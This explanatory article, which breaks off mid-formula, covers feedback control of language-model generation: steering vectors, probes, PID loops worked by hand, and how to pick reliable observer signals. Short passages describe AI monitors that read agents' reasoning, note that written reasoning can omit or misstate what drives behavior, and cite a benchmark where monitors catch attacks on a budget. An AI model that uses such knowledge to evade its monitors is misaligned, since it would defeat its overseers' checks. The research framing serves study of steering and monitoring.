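# Feedback control of language model behavior during generation

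## What closed-loop correction means for a language model

Feedback control of a language model means correcting its behavior while it generates text. A program measures something during the run, compares the measurement with a target and uses the difference to set the next intervention. Control engineers, who design systems such as thermostats and autopilots, call this a closed loop. An open loop keeps applying a correction chosen in advance, whatever happens during the run. Both kinds act on the computation or the text of a single run and leave the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) unchanged.

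### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is called an activation. Each layer adds its result to its input, so later layers work on the accumulated results of earlier ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) worked with models of 24 to 63 layers in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. One of these models, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

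One trip through all the layers is a forward pass. It ends with a score $z_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(z_y/T)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(z_{y'}/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how random the choice of token is. When $T$ is near zero, the top-scoring token gets almost all the probability. A sampler draws one token from the resulting distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special end token.

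Appending each sampled token to the text matters for control because the token becomes input for every token after it. Models also store intermediate results for earlier tokens, known as keys and values, which they use when processing later tokens. A change to a middle-layer activation can therefore affect later tokens in two ways, through the token it helped select and through the keys and values that later layers computed from it.

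Generation is already a loop in a sense, as *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) points out about any model that feeds its own tokens back to itself. But the loop has no target, so the sampling rule has nothing to compare the text against if it drifts toward insult or error.

### Steering vectors, probes and monitors

A steering vector is a direction that makes some behavior more or less likely when added to a model's activations. It is usually computed as a difference in means. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) uses refusal as an example, where the vector is the difference between the model's average activations on a set of harmful prompts and on a set of harmless ones, recorded at layer $k$ and a chosen token position.

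$$r_k = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{target}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{target}}} x_k(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{source}}|}\sum_{q \in D_{\text{source}}} x_k(q)$$

Here $x_k(q)$ is the activation for prompt $q$, and the target set shows the condition the vector should push toward. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages for the two sets were (0.9, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2). The difference is (0.5, 0), because subtraction cancels what the sets share and leaves the contrast. Lee and colleagues instead used the direction along which their contrasting examples varied most.

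Steering adds the vector to an activation, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $h$ is the activation, $v$ the vector and $\alpha$ the strength. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which compares steering with fine-tuning and prompting as ways to adapt models, counts it as an advantage that such changes are local and reversible. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), practitioners still tune $\alpha$ ad hoc; too little leaves the behavior unchanged, and too much degrades the model.

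Steering writes to activations, while a probe reads from them. A probe is a small classifier or regression that estimates a property, such as the toxicity of the text, from an activation. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) fits one probe per layer, each a weighted sum of the activation's numbers followed by a simple squashing function. Taking the dot product of an activation with a steering vector of length one requires even less computation, and *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) uses the result as the strength of a feature. The same vector can thus be used for both measurement and steering, but the measurement is then weak evidence that the steering worked, since adding the vector raises the score by construction.

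"Monitor" is a broader term than "probe". It covers any model or classifier that judges the output, the written reasoning or the activations and can trigger an intervention. One example is a second language model that rates a finished answer and sends it back.

### The parts of a loop

A room thermostat illustrates the basic terms of feedback control. The dial is set to 20 degrees, the thermometer shows 17, and the heater turns on because of the 3-degree difference. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a textbook chapter summary, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation. These parts carry over to a language model as follows.

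| Part | In the room | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The temperature reading | A probe score or a classifier's rating |
| Observer | The thermometer | The probe or classifier that produces the score |
| Setpoint | 20 degrees on the dial | The score at which the loop tries to hold the text |
| Error | Setpoint minus reading | Setpoint minus measured score |
| Controller | The rule that sets the heat | The rule that turns the error into a correction |
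| Actuator | The heater | Adding a vector, reweighting tokens, regenerating text |
| Disturbance | An open window | A new prompt, an unlucky sampled token |

Gain and response are easy to confuse. The designer chooses the gain, which is how large a correction the controller makes per unit of error. The response is how far the behavior moves per unit of correction. It depends on the model, and a designer who misjudges it will choose the wrong gain.

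The thermostat analogy is imperfect. A thermometer measures roughly what the occupant cares about, but no instrument measures honesty or harmlessness directly, so an observer can only estimate them. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) lists ways in which a prompted model also differs from the systems of classical control theory: it operates in discrete tokens, its state grows with every token instead of keeping a fixed size, and either the controller or the model writes the next token, never both. The last difference applies to control through text but not to steering vectors, which shift the model's own choice of token without replacing it.

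### Where a loop can run

The fastest loop runs from layer to layer within a single forward pass, so layers take the place of time steps. In LiSeCo, for example, a probe scores the current activation at each layer that Cheng and Amo Alonso chose to control. If the score is outside an allowed range, the method adds the smallest vector that brings it back inside; otherwise it adds nothing. In a 32-layer model, such a loop can act at most a few dozen times before the model produces the next token.

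A token-level loop takes one step per token, and random sampling disturbs it at each step. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes CLABS, a token-level method that raises the probability of steering when recent tokens have fallen behind a setpoint.

A third loop operates across attempts. A monitor evaluates all or part of an answer, and if the result is bad, the model tries again. Eshraghi and colleagues describe an earlier system, FASB, that falls between this loop and the token loop. It tracks internal states during generation, and when they indicate a problem, it backs up and regenerates the affected tokens.

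The slowest loop runs from turn to turn, in a conversation or an agent's work on a task. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), notes that users refine and correct their instructions over many turns while the model's context accumulates, so its behavior depends on the history. Tests built from isolated questions miss this dependence. For agents, the feedback signal can come from outside the model. A robot-control method in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines the error at each time step as the desired value of a concept minus its current value. To make the robot move higher, the method sets the desired value to twice the initial height and recomputes the steering coefficients as the robot moves.

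Feedback loops at different places can be nested, but closing one does not close the others. LiSeCo, for example, checks activations at every token, but its formula keeps no record from one token to the next, so it cannot distinguish a brief lapse from a sustained drift.

### A test for telling the loops apart

Authors use "closed loop" and "feedback" loosely, and a plain question sorts most cases: does a measurement from this particular run change the correction?

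Steering with a fixed vector is open-loop control, because the program adds the same $\alpha v$ whether the model's answer is polite or abusive. Nosrati and colleagues class this kind of steering as "state-feedback control", apparently because the vector is added to the model's internal state. But feedback requires measuring the state as well as changing it, so the robot paper is more accurate in describing constant coefficients as open loop.

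Conditional steering is open loop, although it uses a measurement from the current run to decide whether to steer. Lee and colleagues compare the prompt's activations with a "condition vector" that represents, for example, harmful requests, and apply a refusal vector only if the similarity crosses a threshold. This check happens once, in the first pass over the prompt. If it succeeds, the refusal vector is applied at the same strength in every later pass, and its effect on the answer cannot change the measurement. According to a control-engineering text from Pearson, a closed loop measures the output under control and uses it to compute the next action, whereas conditional steering measures only the prompt. A closed-loop version would have to repeat the check at every step, using measurements that earlier corrections could have influenced.

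A method counts as closed-loop if it recomputes the steering strength at every token. CLABS does this using a setpoint for the behavior itself. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) instead limits the disruption that the steering vector causes. At each token, its method picks, from a short list of strengths, the largest one that keeps the steered next-token probabilities within a set distance of the unsteered ones. Because the loop measures only this distance, it can't detect whether the wanted behavior has appeared.

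The test also helps classify methods that are easy to misjudge. Directional ablation, which Nguyen and colleagues review, subtracts from each activation its component along a fixed direction $r$, so the correction is $-r(r^\top x)$. Although the direction is fixed, the size of the correction depends on the current activation. Applied at successive layers or tokens, ablation behaves like a loop with a setpoint of zero. Nguyen and colleagues describe their own method, PID Steering, as closed loop, but it computes its error signal from averages over training prompts, so Skifstad and colleagues regard it as open loop in effect once deployed.

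### From cybernetics to steering controllers

Nosrati and colleagues trace the idea that feedback explains self-regulation to Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics on it in 1948. They interpret reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind most chatbots, as a control loop with human preferences as the signal. This loop runs only during training, and the weights are fixed by the time a user types a prompt.

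Research on generation itself began with the question of what an input could make a model do. In 2023, Soatto and colleagues described language models as discrete-time stochastic dynamical systems, meaning systems whose state changes in steps and partly at random. They argued that suitable prompts can steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaningful state, which implies that an adversary could do so too. They also argued that designers could add safeguards similar to obstacle avoidance in robotics. They left questions of closed-loop stability for later work.

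Bhargava and colleagues measured reachability by searching for prompts of at most ten tokens that would make a chosen token the model's next output after a passage of Wikipedia text. They reached the token that actually came next at least 97% of the time, and succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens the model rated most likely. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. These results show how powerful the prompt is as an actuator, but because the search fixes the prompt before the answer starts, they don't establish that anyone can control a model's output throughout a long text.

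In 2024, researchers began running the controller during generation. *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats the stored keys and values and the last layer's output as the system's state, and the sampled token as its noise. Its method, RE-Control, trains a small network to predict from the current state how well the finished answer will score, then adjusts the state at each token to raise that prediction. LiSeCo came out the same year, and PID Steering followed in 2025. A-LQR (Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) computes layer-by-layer corrections from the current activation. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) reports consistent gains over RE-Control by training the predictor on preferences between answers, but only on single-turn prompts, so it does not address correction from one turn to the next.

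### What feedback buys and what it costs

A correction that suits one prompt can ruin the response to another. Lee and colleagues found that in Qwen 1.5 1.8B, a small chat model, a fixed refusal vector raised refusals of harmful prompts from 45.78% to 100%, but also raised refusals of harmless prompts from zero to 96.40%. With the condition check, which examines the prompt once to decide whether to apply the vector, the figures were 90.67% and 2.20%. Across all seven models in the comparison, harmless refusals ranged from 46% to 98.6% with the fixed vector and stayed below 7% with the check. These results support measuring before correcting. They also mean that true feedback control has to outperform this single check as well as the fixed vector.

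It is useful to keep measuring after the prompt because sampled tokens can take the text in a direction the prompt didn't suggest, and each token becomes context for the next. Fixed steering also accumulates error. Eshraghi and colleagues point out that many tokens already agree with the target, so steering them gains little and moves the activations further from those that occurred in training. A feedback loop can steer less when the text is on target and more when it drifts. It can also work with incomplete knowledge of the model, since FBSwiki lists robustness to uncertainty among the main benefits of feedback.

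Closed-loop correction takes extra work and computing time because someone has to collect labeled examples and train the observer, a probe or value network, which then has to run during generation. Kong and colleagues timed several methods on a standard set of test prompts. With Vicuna 7B, a fixed edit took 0.65 hours and the adaptive method, RE-Control, took 0.85; with Falcon 7B, the times were 0.56 and 1.93 hours. Two guided-decoding methods, which score partial text as it emerges, needed about 32 and 47 hours on Vicuna. GPT-4 then compared the outputs of RE-Control and the fixed edit with the dataset's preferred answers. RE-Control won 75.6% of its comparisons on Vicuna and 58.0% on Falcon, while the fixed edit won 64.3% and 52.6%. RE-Control also learned which direction to push from a different source than the fixed edit did, so feedback may not explain the whole difference.

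Feedback can also fail in ways that a fixed correction cannot. A fixed vector may be too strong, but it does not respond to its own effects. A feedback loop can overshoot the setpoint and swing back, and with enough gain the swings may grow instead of dying out. Engineers call a loop stable when its swings do not grow. Noise is another hazard, because random fluctuations in the probe score carry over into the correction.

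Cheng and Amo Alonso can prove that LiSeCo brings an activation into the region its probe classifies as allowed, but extending that guarantee to the generated text requires assumptions they call rigid. A controller that directly changes the quantity its probe measures can bring the measurement into range without correcting the text, just as a thermostat with its thermometer mounted on the radiator can hold a reading of 20 degrees while the room stays cold.

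## A small feedback loop calculated by hand

A loop's failures are easiest to understand in an example small enough to work out on paper. The one used here is invented, and its numbers describe no real model. Let $x$ be how strongly some behavior, such as a formal tone, shows in the text, and let $u$ be the steering strength. From one token to the next, the behavior follows this rule:

$$x(t+1) = 0.8\,x(t) + 0.5\,u(t)$$

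The 0.8 means that 80% of the behavior carries over to the next token, so the formal tone fades without steering. The response is 0.5, so one unit of steering adds 0.5 to $x$. The setpoint is 1, and $x$ starts at 0.

Some real computing systems fit a rule of this form. In *Introduction to Control Theory And Its Application to Computing Systems*, Abdelzaher, Diao and colleagues describe an IBM server whose number of active users followed $y(k) = 0.43\,y(k-1) + 0.47\,u(k-1)$, where $u$ was an adjustable cap on connections. They estimated the two constants by regression on test data. A language model may fit such a linear rule only roughly, or only over a small range.

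The baseline is an open-loop correction, in which the steering $u$ is constant. Then $x$ stops changing when $x = 0.8x + 0.5u$, which gives $x = 2.5u$. A fixed $u = 0.4$ therefore moves the behavior through 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49 toward 1. According to Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, this approach requires exact knowledge of the steady-state gain (here 2.5), which designers usually don't have. If the true response to steering were 0.4 instead of 0.5, $x$ would settle at 0.8. If the response were 0.5 but a prompt lowered $x$ by 0.1 at every token, $x$ would settle at 0.5.

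### Proportional control

A proportional controller makes the correction a fixed multiple of the current error, $u = K(1 - x)$, where $K$ is the gain. Putting this into the rule gives

$$x(t+1) = (0.8 - 0.5K)\,x(t) + 0.5K$$

The loop settles where $x(t+1) = x(t)$, at the value

$$x^* = \frac{0.5K}{0.2 + 0.5K}$$

Subtracting $x^*$ from both sides shows what happens to a deviation from that value:

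$$x(t+1) - x^* = (0.8 - 0.5K)\,\bigl(x(t) - x^*\bigr)$$

So each token multiplies the deviation by $0.8 - 0.5K$. If this factor is between −1 and 1, deviations shrink toward zero and the loop is stable.

With $K = 0.4$, the factor is 0.6. The behavior rises through 0.2, 0.32 and 0.39 and levels off at 0.5, halfway to the setpoint. A proportional controller steers only while there is an error, so at $x = 1$ it would apply no steering and the behavior would fade. At 0.5, the remaining error, called the steady-state error, produces $u = 0.2$, which is just enough to replace what fades.

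A higher gain narrows the gap. With $K = 2$ the loop settles at 0.83, but the factor is −0.2, so $x$ alternates above and below that value as it settles: 1.0, 0.8, 0.84, 0.832. Above $K = 3.6$ the factor falls below −1 and each swing is larger than the one before. With $K = 4$, $x$ goes to 2, then −0.4, then 2.48. The loop settles fastest at $K = 1.6$, where the factor is zero and $x$ reaches its settling value of 0.8 in one token.

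Even with the gain just below the stability limit, the output falls short of the setpoint by about a tenth. Åström and Murray's simulation of a slower system shows the same trade-off. Gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8. In the loop calculated here, a designer with $K = 2$ could raise the setpoint to 1.2 to get an output of 1, but that again requires knowing the response.

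Proportional feedback does offer some protection against a wrong estimate of the response. If the true response is 0.4, the loop with $K = 2$ settles at 0.80 instead of 0.83, a loss of 4%, while the fixed correction loses 20%. Bechhoefer (2005), in *Feedback for physicists*, derives the general rule that feedback divides the effect of small errors in the response by one plus the loop gain, which is a factor of $1 + 2 \times 2.5 = 6$ here.

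### A measurement that arrives late

Suppose the probe's score arrives one token late, perhaps because a separate classifier needs time to run. The controller then applies $u(t) = K(1 - x(t-1))$, and a deviation $d$ from the settling value follows

$$d(t+1) = 0.8\,d(t) - 0.5K\,d(t-1)$$

Substituting $d(t) = z^t$ gives $z^2 - 0.8z + 0.5K = 0$, whose roots multiply to $0.5K$. When $K$ is above 0.32, the roots are complex conjugates with magnitude $\sqrt{0.5K}$, so $d(t)$ oscillates. The oscillations shrink only if this magnitude is below 1, so the gain $K$ must be below 2. The one-token delay therefore lowers the limit on the gain from 3.6 to 2.

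The gain of 2, which settled within a few tokens when the measurement was current, now makes $x$ swing between about −0.16 and 1.83 indefinitely. A two-token delay lowers the limit on the gain further, to about 1.35. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Designing Control Systems* (2011) demonstrates the effect with a robot that must stop at a set distance from a wall. At the ideal gain, the robot reaches that distance in one step, but when the sensor reading is one step old, the same gain makes it move back and forth past the target.

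### Integral and derivative terms

An integral term adds up past errors, so the correction can persist after the error is gone:

$$u(t) = K\,e(t) + I(t), \qquad I(t+1) = I(t) + K_i\,e(t)$$

Here $e(t) = 1 - x(t)$ is the error, $K_i$ is the integral gain, and $I$ is the running total of past errors, which starts at zero. Nguyen and colleagues also leave the current error out of the total. Some textbook code includes it, which would change the numbers below slightly.

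With $K = 0.4$ and $K_i = 0.1$, $x$ no longer stalls at 0.5. It reaches 0.72 after five tokens and 0.96 after ten, peaks at 1.013 and settles at exactly 1. Åström and Murray prove that any loop with an integral term has zero error if it settles. If the error settled at any other value, the integral would keep growing, so the correction would not have settled. Their proof does not assume that the system is linear. For activations, which are vectors, Nguyen and colleagues add that the integral cancels only the part of a disturbance that the correction can reach.

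The controller settles at $u = 0.4$, the same strength as the fixed correction, so feedback gives no better final value when nothing disturbs the loop and the designer knows how $x$ responds to $u$. Feedback helps when a prompt lowers $x$ by 0.1 at every token. The integral term then raises $u$ to 0.6 and returns $x$ to 1, whereas under the fixed correction $x$ settles at 0.5.

Raising the integral gain to 0.5 speeds up the rise and causes a large overshoot. The behavior passes the setpoint at the fourth token, peaks at 1.61 at the sixth and drops to 0.62 at the twelfth. By the time $x$ reaches 1, the integral has grown to more than twice the 0.4 it needs, and it shrinks only while $x$ is above the setpoint. The swings shrink by about 8% per token. With $K = 0.4$, any integral gain above 0.8 makes them grow.

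A derivative term adds $K_d\,(e(t) - e(t-1))$ to the correction, so the controller also responds to how fast the error is changing. Åström and Murray interpret the proportional and derivative terms together as acting on a prediction of the error, made by extending its current trend in a straight line. If $x$ is rising quickly toward the setpoint, the derivative term reduces the correction before $x$ gets there. A controller with all three terms is called a PID controller, and one without the derivative term is called a PI controller.

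In this example, the derivative term does little to lower the peak. With $K_i = 0.5$, a derivative gain of 0.4 lowers it only from 1.61 to 1.57, if the controller computes the change from $x$ itself so that the first step causes no jump. Raising the proportional gain from 0.4 to 1.6 lowers the peak to 1.10. Industrial controllers often omit the derivative. In a survey of power-plant controllers that Åström and Murray cite, 94.4% were PI and 3.7% were PID.

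### A noisy probe

So far the controller has worked with the true value of $x$. A real probe adds noise, which Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, lists alongside instability among the drawbacks of feedback. Suppose the probe reads $x + n$, where $n$ is a fresh random error at each token with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Under proportional control the noise enters $x$ with weight $0.5K$, and the factor from before carries it forward, so the variance it causes in $x$ is

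$$\frac{(0.5K)^2}{1 - (0.8 - 0.5K)^2}\;\sigma^2$$

This is about $0.06\sigma^2$ at $K = 0.4$, $1.04\sigma^2$ at $K = 2$ and $4.4\sigma^2$ at $K = 3$. At $K = 3$, the behavior fluctuates more than the probe's errors do. A derivative term is especially sensitive to noise because the difference between two independent readings has twice the noise variance of one reading.

A fixed correction adds no measurement noise, but it doesn't counter random disturbances either. Suppose sampled tokens also push $x$ up or down at random, with variance $s^2$ per token. Under the fixed correction, these pushes build up to a variance of $2.78s^2$ in $x$. Proportional control at $K = 2$ cuts that to $1.04s^2$ but adds $1.04\sigma^2$ from probe noise, so it keeps $x$ steadier than the fixed correction only if $\sigma^2$ is less than about $1.7s^2$. This limit rises to about $19s^2$ at $K = 0.4$ and falls to $0.19s^2$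 at $K = 3$. Feedback from a noisy probe can therefore still help if the gain is low.

### A biased probe

Averaging over many tokens reduces noise but does not remove a constant bias. If the probe reads 0.3 too high at every token, the integral stops changing only when the reading equals 1, which means the true value is 0.7. The loop's logs would then show an error of zero. A proportional controller with $K = 2$ and no integral would settle at a true value of 0.58 and a reading of 0.88, so the logs would show at least part of the shortfall.

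No controller setting fixes this, because in Bechhoefer's equations the setpoint and the sensor error enter the loop only as a difference. A probe that reads 0.3 too high therefore has the same effect on $x$ as a setpoint of 0.7. The fixed correction of 0.4 doesn't use the probe, so it holds $x$ at 1 if the designer has modeled the response correctly. A feedback loop depends less on a correct model of the response but more on a correct measurement.

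Bias does more damage when two integral controllers act on the same behavior. If one probe reads 0.3 too high and the other 0.1 too high, the two readings can't both equal 1. With equal gains, $x$ settles at 0.8 while one integral climbs and the other falls, each canceling the other's steering, until something reaches its limit. Power grids have a related problem. *Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems* (2017) shows that biased measurements at separate local controllers can make pure integral control unstable.

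### A limit on the steering strength

Overly strong steering degrades the text, so suppose we cap the actuator at $u = 0.3$. Since $x$ settles at $2.5u$, it can't exceed 0.75, whatever the controller commands.

The integral makes this worse through an effect called windup. With $K = 0.4$ and $K_i = 0.1$, the error levels off at 0.25, so the integral grows by 0.025 at every token without any effect on $x$. By token 40 it reaches 1.375, and the controller is commanding almost five times what the actuator can deliver. If the setpoint then drops to 0.5, the behavior is too strong, but the accumulated integral keeps the command above the limit for another 39 tokens, during which $x$ stays at 0.75. It takes 51 tokens for $x$ to come within 0.05 of the new setpoint.

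Åström and Murray give the example of a car on cruise control that reaches a hill so steep that the throttle opens fully. By the time the car returns to its set speed, the integral has grown so large that the throttle stays fully open, and the car goes well past that speed before it settles.

The table lists the cases. "PI" means $K = 0.4$ with the integral gain shown, and the setpoint is 1 unless the row specifies a different one.

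| Case | Settings | Final value of $x$ | Behavior on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed correction | $u = 0.4$ | 1 | Smooth rise |
| Low gain | $K = 0.4$ | 0.5 | Smooth rise |
| High gain | $K = 2$ | 0.83 | Alternates around the final value |
| Excessive gain | $K = 4$ | None | Growing swings |
| One-token delay | $K = 2$ | None | Constant swings, −0.16 to 1.83 |
| Weak integral | PI, $K_i = 0.1$ | 1 | Peak of 1.01 |
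| Strong integral | PI, $K_i = 0.5$ | 1 | Peak of 1.61 |
| Noisy probe | $K = 2$ | 0.83 on average | Fluctuates with 1.04 times the noise variance |
| Probe reads 0.3 high | PI, $K_i = 0.1$ | 0.7 | Reading settles at 1 |
| Steering limit of 0.3 | PI, $K_i = 0.1$ | 0.75 | Integral grows without end |
| Same limit, setpoint then drops to 0.5 | PI, $K_i = 0.1$ | 0.5 | Stuck at 0.75 for about 40 tokens |

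### Remedies and what they cost

Lowering the gain helps with delay, noise and overshoot. Going from $K = 2$ to $K = 0.4$ cuts the variance from probe noise by a factor of almost 17 and brings the loop well inside the limit for a one-token delay. But under proportional control, it also lowers the settling value from 0.83 to 0.5. With integral control, lowering the gain leaves the final value unchanged but slows the response. The behavior first passes the setpoint at token 13 when $K_i = 0.1$, compared with token 4 when $K_i = 0.5$. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control*, which works through the example of a motor with a slow sensor, warns that a gain low enough to guarantee stability can leave hardly any benefit from feedback.

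Filtering smooths the measurement before the controller uses it, for example by averaging each new reading with the previous smoothed value. At $K = 2$, this averaging cuts the variance that noise causes in $x$ from 1.04 to 0.44 times the noise variance. But the smoothed reading lags behind the true value, so the first peak rises from 1.0 to 1.3, and deviations shrink by only about 37% per token instead of 80%.

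A leaky integral loses a fraction of its total at each step, for example $I(t+1) = 0.9\,I(t) + 0.1\,e(t)$. At the steering limit of 0.3, the total levels off at 0.25 instead of growing, so the steering weakens as soon as the setpoint drops. The drawback is that a constant error can now sustain a constant correction, so the steady-state error returns. Without the steering limit, the loop settles at 0.78, which is better than the 0.5 of proportional control alone but still below 1. Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the leaky integral in CLABS, their token-level controller, also reduces the offset without removing it. *A Control Perspective on Training PINNs* (2025), which applies integral control to the training of neural networks, notes that the leak also reduces the effect of noise.

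Clamping, or conditional integration, keeps the full integral but stops adding to it while the command exceeds the actuator's limit. In the windup example, this brings $x$ within 0.05 of the new setpoint in 3 tokens instead of 51. The frozen integral is slightly wrong for the new setpoint, so $x$ dips to 0.45 before it recovers. Back-calculation is a gentler alternative. It feeds the difference between the commanded and applied steering back into the integral, which pulls the integral toward a value the actuator can deliver. Åström and Murray caution that if this pull is too strong, measurement noise can wrongly reset the integral.

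The best anti-windup method depends on the system. *Anti-Windup in PID Control* (Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues, 2026) compared clamping, back-calculation and several hybrids in simulation, and none performed best in every case. When the setpoint was out of reach, the wrong choice could make the accumulated error up to 15 times that of the best method. No anti-windup method makes the actuator stronger, as the University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* stresses, so the invented loop cannot reach a setpoint of 1 while the limit is 0.3.

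Lower gains, filters and clamps also don't correct a biased probe, because they all act on the reading it gives them. A reading that is 0.3 too high is still 0.3 too high after smoothing. Finding the bias requires a second measurement of the behavior that does not share the probe's error.

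## Choosing a signal and checking that it can be trusted

The probe in the hand-worked loop was wrong by a constant 0.3, but the errors of real observers change with the topic, the wording and sometimes the correction itself. A signal can therefore track a behavior well in ordinary text and stop tracking it as soon as a controller acts on the signal.

### Six candidate signals

The candidates differ in how soon they arrive and what they cost.

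| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | Extra cost | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | A property that a small classifier reads off one layer | Before the next token | Labeled data, then almost nothing per token | Picks up a correlate of the property; registers the steering itself |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | How active one entry in a learned dictionary is | Before the next token | Training and running the autoencoder | Discards information that the decision needs |
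| Text classifier | A property of the words so far | After enough words to judge | A second model's run over the text | Lags; misjudges short fragments |
| Reward model | Predicted human preference for an answer | Usually after the whole answer | A second model's run for every answer | Overrates some bad answers |
| Token entropy or confidence | How widely the next-token probabilities spread | At every token | Almost nothing | Misses confident errors |
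| Written reasoning or self-report | What the model writes about its plan or state | Before or after the answer | Extra tokens and a monitor to read them | Omits or misstates what drives the behavior |

An activation probe is quick enough for a controller to act on its reading within the same forward pass. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested how early such a reading becomes useful. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is looped, so it runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on synthetic logic questions to predict whether the final answer would be right, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's confidence in its own tokens reached 0.515 as a predictor. AUROC is the chance that a predictor scores a random correct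 answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. A single feature is often easier to interpret than a probe's thousands of weights, but the rewriting can lose information. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026), a benchmark that scores observers by the decisions they lead to, includes a task in which a monitor has a limited budget for catching attacks. A readout of 127 autoencoder features let more attacks through than a probe on all 3,584 numbers of the same layer. On this data, the autoencoder had 115 features active at a time instead of the 240 reported in its documentation, so a poor fit may explain part of the gap.

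Text classifiers are slower because they may need a full sentence before they can judge tone or toxicity, and this delay limits the gain a loop can safely use. But a steering vector can raise a classifier's score only by changing the words. Using a classifier may also lose little accuracy. Kirin fine-tuned a language model to read the same 48 tokens of reasoning, and the model predicted correctness about as well as the probe did. Erramilli uses the term "redundant signal" for an internal reading that repeats what the prompt or output already reveals.

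A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers and gives each finished answer a single score, so it suits a feedback loop that generates a whole answer before each correction. To use that score at every token, a designer needs something like RE-Control's value network, which predicts the final score from a partial answer. The network's prediction errors add to the reward model's errors.

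Entropy comes almost free because the model already computes the probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$$

If two tokens each have probability 0.5, $H$ is 0.69, whether the tokens are "yes" and "no" or "big" and "large". Only the first pair reflects doubt about the answer. A model can also be confident but wrong, and such errors are hard to detect from $H$. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker separated uncertain errors, in which the model's wrong answer appeared in at most two of five further samples, from confident errors, in which it appeared in at least four. Steering three models toward "unknown" raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, but by only 2 to 5 points on confident ones.

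Written reasoning is the only one of the candidate signals that can state a plan in words. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, developers typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors perform better when they can read the reasoning than when they see only the actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor.

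### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

A high AUROC on held-out examples shows only that a probe works on examples like those it was trained on. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on activations to predict whether a statement was true, and how Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes fail on changes as simple as negation. The probes may have learned something that correlated with truth in the training statements. The 2026 study therefore prioritizes transfer to new data over accuracy on familiar data.

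A probe's results can also mislead if its input reveals the answer or its labels are wrong. Earlier versions of Kirin's study gave the probe everything before the line that announces the final answer. An audit found that 871 of 1,557 answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. On a set of grade-school math problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct under a limit of 224 tokens. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that Kirin could parse were correct. Many answers had been labeled wrong because of the token limit.

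Even with a clean test, a probe may detect hard questions rather than wrong answers. On 1,164 further questions, Kirin found that token confidence plus simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. A control loop can't change the prompt once generation starts, so it needs a signal that separates good from bad continuations of the same prompt. Kirin tested the probe on pairs of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. It scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs, but there were only 73 pairs, all from one type of task.

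AUROC also depends only on how a probe ranks examples, whereas a loop with a setpoint uses the score's actual value. If all of a probe's scores double, its AUROC stays the same, but the controller reacts twice as strongly to every change in behavior. In the hand-worked loop, that would turn a stable gain of 2 into an effective gain of 4, which makes the swings grow.

AUROC also doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. In one *ObserverBench* task, Erramilli tested a monitor with a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on a limited intervention budget. The monitor used the budget badly because it treated minor and serious violations alike. On another task, with the model Gemma, the monitor with the better AUROC had the worse outcome.

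### Reading a behavior and changing it

A probe's weights may not work as a steering vector, although designers often use them as one on the theory that whatever detects a behavior should also produce it. For example, suppose each activation consists of two numbers. Formal texts average 1 higher than informal ones on the first number and the same on the second. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8.

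Using the first number alone gives an AUROC of 0.76. The best linear probe has weights $(1, -0.8)$ and reaches 0.88, because subtracting the second number cancels much of the variation the two share. But the second number is unrelated to formality, so steering along $(1, -0.8)$ would lower it needlessly. The difference between the group averages, $(1, 0)$, is a better steering direction because it changes only the first number.

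Sadeghi and Becker tested this on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

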